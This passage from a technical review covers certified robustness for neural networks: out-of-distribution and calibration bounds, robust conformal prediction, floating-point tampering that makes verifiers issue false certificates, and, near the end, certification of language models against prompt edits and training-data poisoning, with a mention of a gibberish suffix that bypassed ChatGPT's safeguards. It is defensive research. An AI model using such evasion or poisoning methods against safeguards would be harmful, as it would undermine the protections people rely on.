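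1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.155

Training lowers these bounds on a large collection of unfamiliar images and uses the ordinary loss on familiar ones. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, GOOD guarantees a confidence below 22.7% at a radius of 0.01. Complete uncertainty would mean a confidence of 10%. The guarantee has no failure probability, and it resembles the one Wicker and colleagues reported for a nonsense traffic sign.

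As in the dropout experiments, the AUC measures how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The guaranteed AUC uses the proved upper bound for each unfamiliar image. None of the unfamiliar data sets were used for training.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Radius | Accuracy | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
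| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The guarantee for house numbers is strong, and the attacks show that it is close to the true worst case. The guarantees are much weaker when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. For letters against digits, and for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC is below the 50% expected from guessing.

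For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case loss only to the 80% of unfamiliar training images that were easiest to bound. The unfamiliar images still included some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on all of them made the network unsure about familiar images too. Using the worst-case loss on every unfamiliar image raised the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 to 54.2% but lowered the AUC without attack to 70.0%.

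A network trained with GOOD is as accurate on CIFAR-10 as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to keep its labels stable at 2/255. GOOD avoids this loss because it restricts the network mainly on images that the network does not have to classify. For the same reason, it does not protect familiar images, so an attacker may still alter a picture of a cat so that the network confidently labels it a dog.

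### Certified calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. An attacker can damage calibration without changing any predicted label. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ImageNet classifier this way at a radius of 2/255. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points. With adversarial training, the error rose less, from 9.0 to 13.5 points.

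Emde and colleagues use smoothing to certify each label and find a range for its confidence. These ranges give an exact worst case for the Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The worst case uses the lowest confidence for every correct prediction and the highest for every wrong one. For example, if two correct predictions have lower limits of 0.7 and 0.6 and a wrong one has an upper limit of 0.8, the worst-case score is (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.8²)/3 ≈ 0.30.

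The calibration error is harder to bound because it compares average confidence with accuracy within bins of predictions that have similar confidence. Suppose a bin contains one correct and one wrong prediction, and both confidences can range from 0.6 to 0.7. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one has 0.7, which gives an average confidence of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.15. The calibration error is larger, at 0.20, when both confidences are 0.7. An attacker can also push predictions from one bin into another.

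Emde and colleagues express the search for the worst case as a mixed-integer program and solve it approximately. Their solution can fall short of the true maximum, so the result, which they call an approximate certificate, is an estimate and not a sound upper bound. Both of their measures also describe one fixed set of test images and do not bound the calibration error on future inputs.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method that needs no smoothing or retraining. For each bin, they add three terms: the calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for the limited sample, and L · R, where R is the attack radius and L limits how fast the confidence can change. They call the sum a certified bound, but it isn't one, for two reasons:

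- They set L to the steepest gradient measured at the images themselves. The confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball.
- The allowance for the limited sample has to cover any loss of accuracy under attack. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits random variation between samples, not changes that an attacker chooses. With 1,000 images in a bin, the allowance is 4.3 points, even if an attack could change 20% of the labels.

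The experiments confirm that the bound can fail. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, it held in 90% to 99% of the bins on medical images like those used for calibration, under random noise and four standard attacks. It held less often on three data sets whose test images differed from the calibration images. None of the attacks targeted calibration. For two of the vision transformers, the method's estimates typically differed from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

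### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whichever network is used. The user first computes the score of the correct label for each example set aside for calibration. With 999 such examples, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 100th-lowest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold.

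The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it falls below the threshold 10% of the time. An attacker alters the new input but not the calibration examples, which breaks the assumption. Coverage can fall sharply even when the change is too small to see.

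Robust versions use certified bounds to allow for the attack. One version computes an upper bound on each label's score over the ball around the received input, and includes every label whose bound reaches the threshold. If the correct label's score on the original input reached the threshold, its upper bound does too, so the label stays in the set. Another version replaces the calibration scores with certified lower bounds, which lowers the threshold. In both cases, the probability that the set contains the correct label for every permitted change is at least 90%.

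The drawback is a larger set. The next example uses a threshold of 0.3, scores averaged under noise with σ = 0.5, and bounds from the simple smoothing formula.

| Label | Score | Upper bound at radius 0.25 | Upper bound at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The ordinary set contains only A. The robust set adds B at a radius of 0.25 and C at 0.5. A set with every label would always contain the true one, so the guarantee is useful only if the sets stay small.

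Estimating average scores takes many passes per input, and with fewer passes the sets quickly grow because the estimates are less certain. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid this by adding noise once to every calibration example and once to the new input. Their method, RCP1, certifies the coverage of the whole procedure instead of individual scores. If coverage without attack is β, coverage under an attack of size r is at least

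Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, a coverage of 90% could fall to 78% at a radius of 0.25 and to 61% at 0.5. To guarantee 90% under attack at those radii, the user therefore aims for 96.3% or 98.9% coverage without attack. A radius of 1 requires 99.95%, which takes at least 1,900 calibration examples to establish. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that RCP1's sets are about as large as those of BinCP, an earlier smoothing method, when BinCP uses 70 to 110 passes per input.

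Individual inputs can do much worse than the average. Suppose that, over the random noise, half the inputs have an 80% chance of coverage and the other half are always covered, for an average of 90%. Under an attack of size σ/2, the formula guarantees 63% for the first half and 100% for the second. These guarantees average 82%, above the 78% the formula gives for β = 90%. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that this average is never lower than the formula's value. But the guarantee also averages over the noise, and an attacker could break it if the noise were fixed.

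Users can also keep the small ordinary sets and calculate how much coverage an attack could remove. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds this loss for all attack budgets at once. Lipschitz-bounded networks make the calculation fast, because an attack of size ε can remove the correct label only when the original score was within L · ε of the threshold.

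A conformal set can also serve as a rejection rule, with the system answering only when the set contains a single label. A wrong answer then means that the set missed the correct label, so with 95% robust coverage, the system answers wrongly on at most 5% of all inputs under attack. But if only 10% of the inputs get a single label, half of the system's answers could be wrong.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

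Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use the same kind of average guarantee to replace most of the sampling in randomized smoothing. Their method, ProxC, certifies a prediction if the network is confident enough about a single noisy copy. It chooses the confidence threshold in advance:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 calibration images, which need no labels.
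2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that few of the images without a smoothing certificate can pass.

ProxC guarantees a low rate of false approvals, where it certifies an altered input even though the attack has changed the prediction. To limit this rate to 5% with σ = 0.5, at most 2.7% of the calibration images may pass without a smoothing certificate at a radius of 0.14. At a radius of 0.75, the maximum share falls to 0.08%. Verifying such a low rate takes about 1,200 images, so ProxC cannot certify anything at that radius with 500.

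The table compares ProxC with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. ProxC still uses 50 noisy copies to choose the label.

| Method | Share of images certified | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing when it refuses | 72.4% | 829 |

The combined method certifies 2.3 percentage points more images than smoothing alone, but only because it includes images that smoothing did not certify. Some of these may still be robust, so 2.3% is an upper estimate of the share of images certified wrongly. The trade-off for the saving also worsens at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC alone certifies 29.0% of the images, compared with 54.7% for smoothing.

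A marginal guarantee like this one is weaker than a certificate for each input. The 0.1% failure probability of ordinary smoothing applies to every input separately, whereas ProxC's 5% is an average over inputs, calibration sets and noise. The rate for a particular calibration set can be higher, and one vision transformer had a measured rate of 5.8% at radius 0.

The 5% also refers to all inputs, not just the ones that ProxC certifies. If it certifies 29% of inputs, the guarantee allows about one in six of its certificates to be false.

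Errors can also concentrate in one group. If stop signs make up 4% of the inputs to a traffic-sign classifier, every certificate for an altered stop sign could be false and the guarantee would still hold. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the limit for rare classes. They also assume that the attacker does not control which original inputs arrive, because an attacker who did could submit only stop signs.

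## What can a valid certificate leave unprotected?

A certificate with a correct proof can still leave a system exposed, because the network that runs may differ slightly from the one in the proof, or because an attacker may make changes outside the perturbation set. Other certificates are false because the reasoning behind them is wrong, as with cascades of certified networks.

### Real numbers and floating point

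Most certificates treat a network as a function of real numbers, calculated without rounding. But computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 2^24 leaves it unchanged. Calculating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right therefore gives 0 in this format, but 1 in the 64-bit format. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both. The order matters for neural networks because parallel processors split long sums and may combine the parts in a different order on each run.

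Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find false proofs from two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can be safe in exact arithmetic but misclassify most inputs on a particular machine. The attack worked against every verifier they tested. A verifier that calculates without rounding would not help, because it would analyse the network in exact arithmetic and not as it runs on the machine.

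Certifiers can also make numerical errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe flaws in GloRo's code in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The code adds 10^−9 to a divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which makes its estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant far too low when the weights are very small. The researchers repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which does not meaningfully change the constant. They then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. A second bug made the code certify, at every radius, any input on which all classes have equal scores, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.

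Their replacement calculates with exact fractions, and they used the Dafny program verifier to prove that the code meets its specification. It certifies 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code on the same network. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. The proof still assumes that the network itself runs without rounding.

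### A false certificate from a verified certifier

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this assumption matters in practice. Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true radius, which might leave enough margin to absorb rounding errors. For ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search around the certified test images at the standard radii found none.

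The result changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network's weights. The altered network adds one million to every unit in its last hidden layer, and the output layer then subtracts the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two steps almost entirely cancel, and adding constants does not change the Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the computer rounds 1,000,000.03 to 1,000,000. Subtracting the million then leaves 0 instead of 0.03.

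The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of those, Murray found another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classifies differently. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates on FashionMNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, and the search may have missed others.

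A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that runs has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding. An input x passes if, for every rival class,

computed margin at x > L · ε + E_x + E_ball

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin over that class, E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input in the ball. The proof needs both error bounds because it relates the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, uses L to bound the exact margin at a nearby x', and then relates that to the computed margin at x'. The error bounds accumulate across layers, since each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most about its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its values.

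The table shows the share of test images certified in each case. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to tighten the allowances.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Assuming no rounding | With rounding allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
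| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 result is much worse because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while L · ε grows only with the radius. The two networks have the same design, but input size is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and only 35 times for EMNIST. Many of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates were probably true, since the search found no false ones at this radius for the ordinary network.

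Murray's method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. ERAN, the only comparable public verifier Murray knew of, verified at most 0.02% of the images in its 32-bit mode for four of five classifiers, even with a smaller perturbation set. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates because of rounding. Murray's method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses for training. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised hardware does not follow. Murray machine-checked the proof of the theory but did not verify the program that implements it.

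### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a reported counterexample. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only to within a small tolerance, which could change the problem. Suppose the margin is 1.00005 − x for x between 0 and 1. It never falls below 0.00005, so the prediction is robust. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is negative. The same instance could then have both a correct proof of robustness and an accepted counterexample.

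Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The submitted input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and overrides any claimed proof. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 10^−4, the result goes into a separate category, where the tool that submitted it gets full points and tools that claimed a proof lose none.

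This makes the results reproducible, but they still depend on how the reference program rounds. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. A proof from one of them could be correct for the ideal network even though rounding creates a counterexample when the network is actually run.

### Attacked inputs can have certificates too

Even with exact arithmetic, a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes certificates much less useful for security than the word "guarantee" suggests.

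Suppose a classifier takes a single number and predicts class A below 0 and class B above it. An attacker takes a clean input of class A at −0.6 and moves it to 0.5. The clean input is 0.6 from the decision boundary and the altered one is 0.5 away, so a system that requires a certified radius of 0.4 accepts both. The certificate for the altered input is valid, because the prediction is B everywhere within 0.5 of it. But the prediction is wrong, and the operator, who sees only the altered input, can't tell that it started on the other side of the boundary.

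In the same example, the attacker had to move the input by at least 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, because two certified balls with different predictions cannot overlap. Starting closer to the boundary, at −0.1, would have made the attack easier, but the attacker would still have needed to reach 0.4 to get the certificate. An attacker limited to changes of 0.4 therefore cannot turn a correctly classified input into a certified error. Kolter and Wong's detector is based on this principle. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's limit is known. In deployment, however, the operator usually cannot enforce a limit.

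They also point out that a classifier that makes the same prediction for every input would be certified everywhere, despite its low accuracy. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can learn from a published radius which changes are too small to work. An attacker with a full copy of the model gains less from the published radius, since they can compute it themselves.

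Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates may become "security theater", with users neglecting other protections because they believe the model is safe. The risk is plausible, but they support the claim with argument rather than a study of how users behave.

### Why certificates are still useful

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had defended certificates two years earlier in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They mainly argue that certificates end the contest between attackers and defenders inside the stated set. A sound certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed attack is evidence only about the attacks available at the time. No new attack can therefore overturn a sound certificate as Feng and colleagues' corrected attacks overturned earlier robustness claims for Bayesian networks.

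A system can also check for a certificate as it runs and abstain whenever the check fails. Certified accuracy on a test set then estimates how often predictions on new inputs from the same source will be both correct and certified, but it does not identify which predictions those will be.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certified defences have had little practical uptake, and that companies deploy models despite knowing about adversarial examples.

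### Changes outside the norm ball

A norm ball leaves out many changes that a real attacker could make. It also includes some that require altering every pixel independently, which most attackers can't do because they lack full control of the input.

Rotating or shifting an image hardly changes how it looks, but can move it far outside the certified ball. If a 32-by-32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each. That is an ℓ2 distance of 9.8, about 70 times the common certified radius of 36/255. Placing a white five-by-five-pixel sticker on the black half changes 75 values, a distance of 8.7. Even randomized ablation has a median certificate of only seven pixels on CIFAR-10, so it would usually not cover the sticker's 25.

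Adding a new object can also change the correct answer. If a pedestrian steps onto an empty road, a pedestrian detector should change its prediction. A ball large enough to include such changes would be the wrong perturbation set, because robustness on it would require the detector to give the same prediction with or without the pedestrian.

An attacker can also leave the ball by using a different norm. Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for inputs with d values. A certificate with an ℓp radius of r covers ℓq changes up to

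r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, however many pixels the image has. An attacker can move the image outside the certified set by changing a single value by 9/255, even though the total change is tiny.

Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can define exactly when two images have the same meaning, so a proof has to start from a simpler set. They regard robustness to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. On this view, failing to meet the requirement is a good reason to reject a network, but meeting it does not show that the network can handle rotations or stickers.

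### Certificates for large language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness, so researchers have to specify which edits to a prompt to allow. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify language models against small changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. They adapt randomized smoothing to text by using altered prompts in place of noisy images, grouping the prompts by meaning and filtering out unsuitable ones. They report stronger bounds and less computation than earlier certified methods, which relied on deleting words or on simpler ways of removing noise.

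*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. These changes systematically shift the average output of parts of the network. Correcting for this shift recovers much of the lost performance and lets more inputs receive a certificate, without retraining the model. But a guarantee about random wordings need not cover the most damaging one, which an attacker would look for.

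In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the attacker changes the training data instead of the prompt. The method builds on Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one vote. This works well for classification, but a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones.

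Some token changes are also harmless. A safe answer might begin with "To" instead of "You", and this would count as a failure under a certificate that required identical text. The paper's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, instead certifies that poisoning cannot produce particular harmful outputs. It covers single tokens, phrases and multi-turn conversations, though its tight bounds for longer sequences make generation slow.

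Mangal and colleagues use a different attack to illustrate how vulnerable language models are, in which a string of gibberish at the end of a prompt led ChatGPT to bypass its safeguards. This string lies outside all three kinds of perturbation set because an attacker chooses it deliberately, it is not a synonym for anything in the prompt, and it leaves the training data unchanged.
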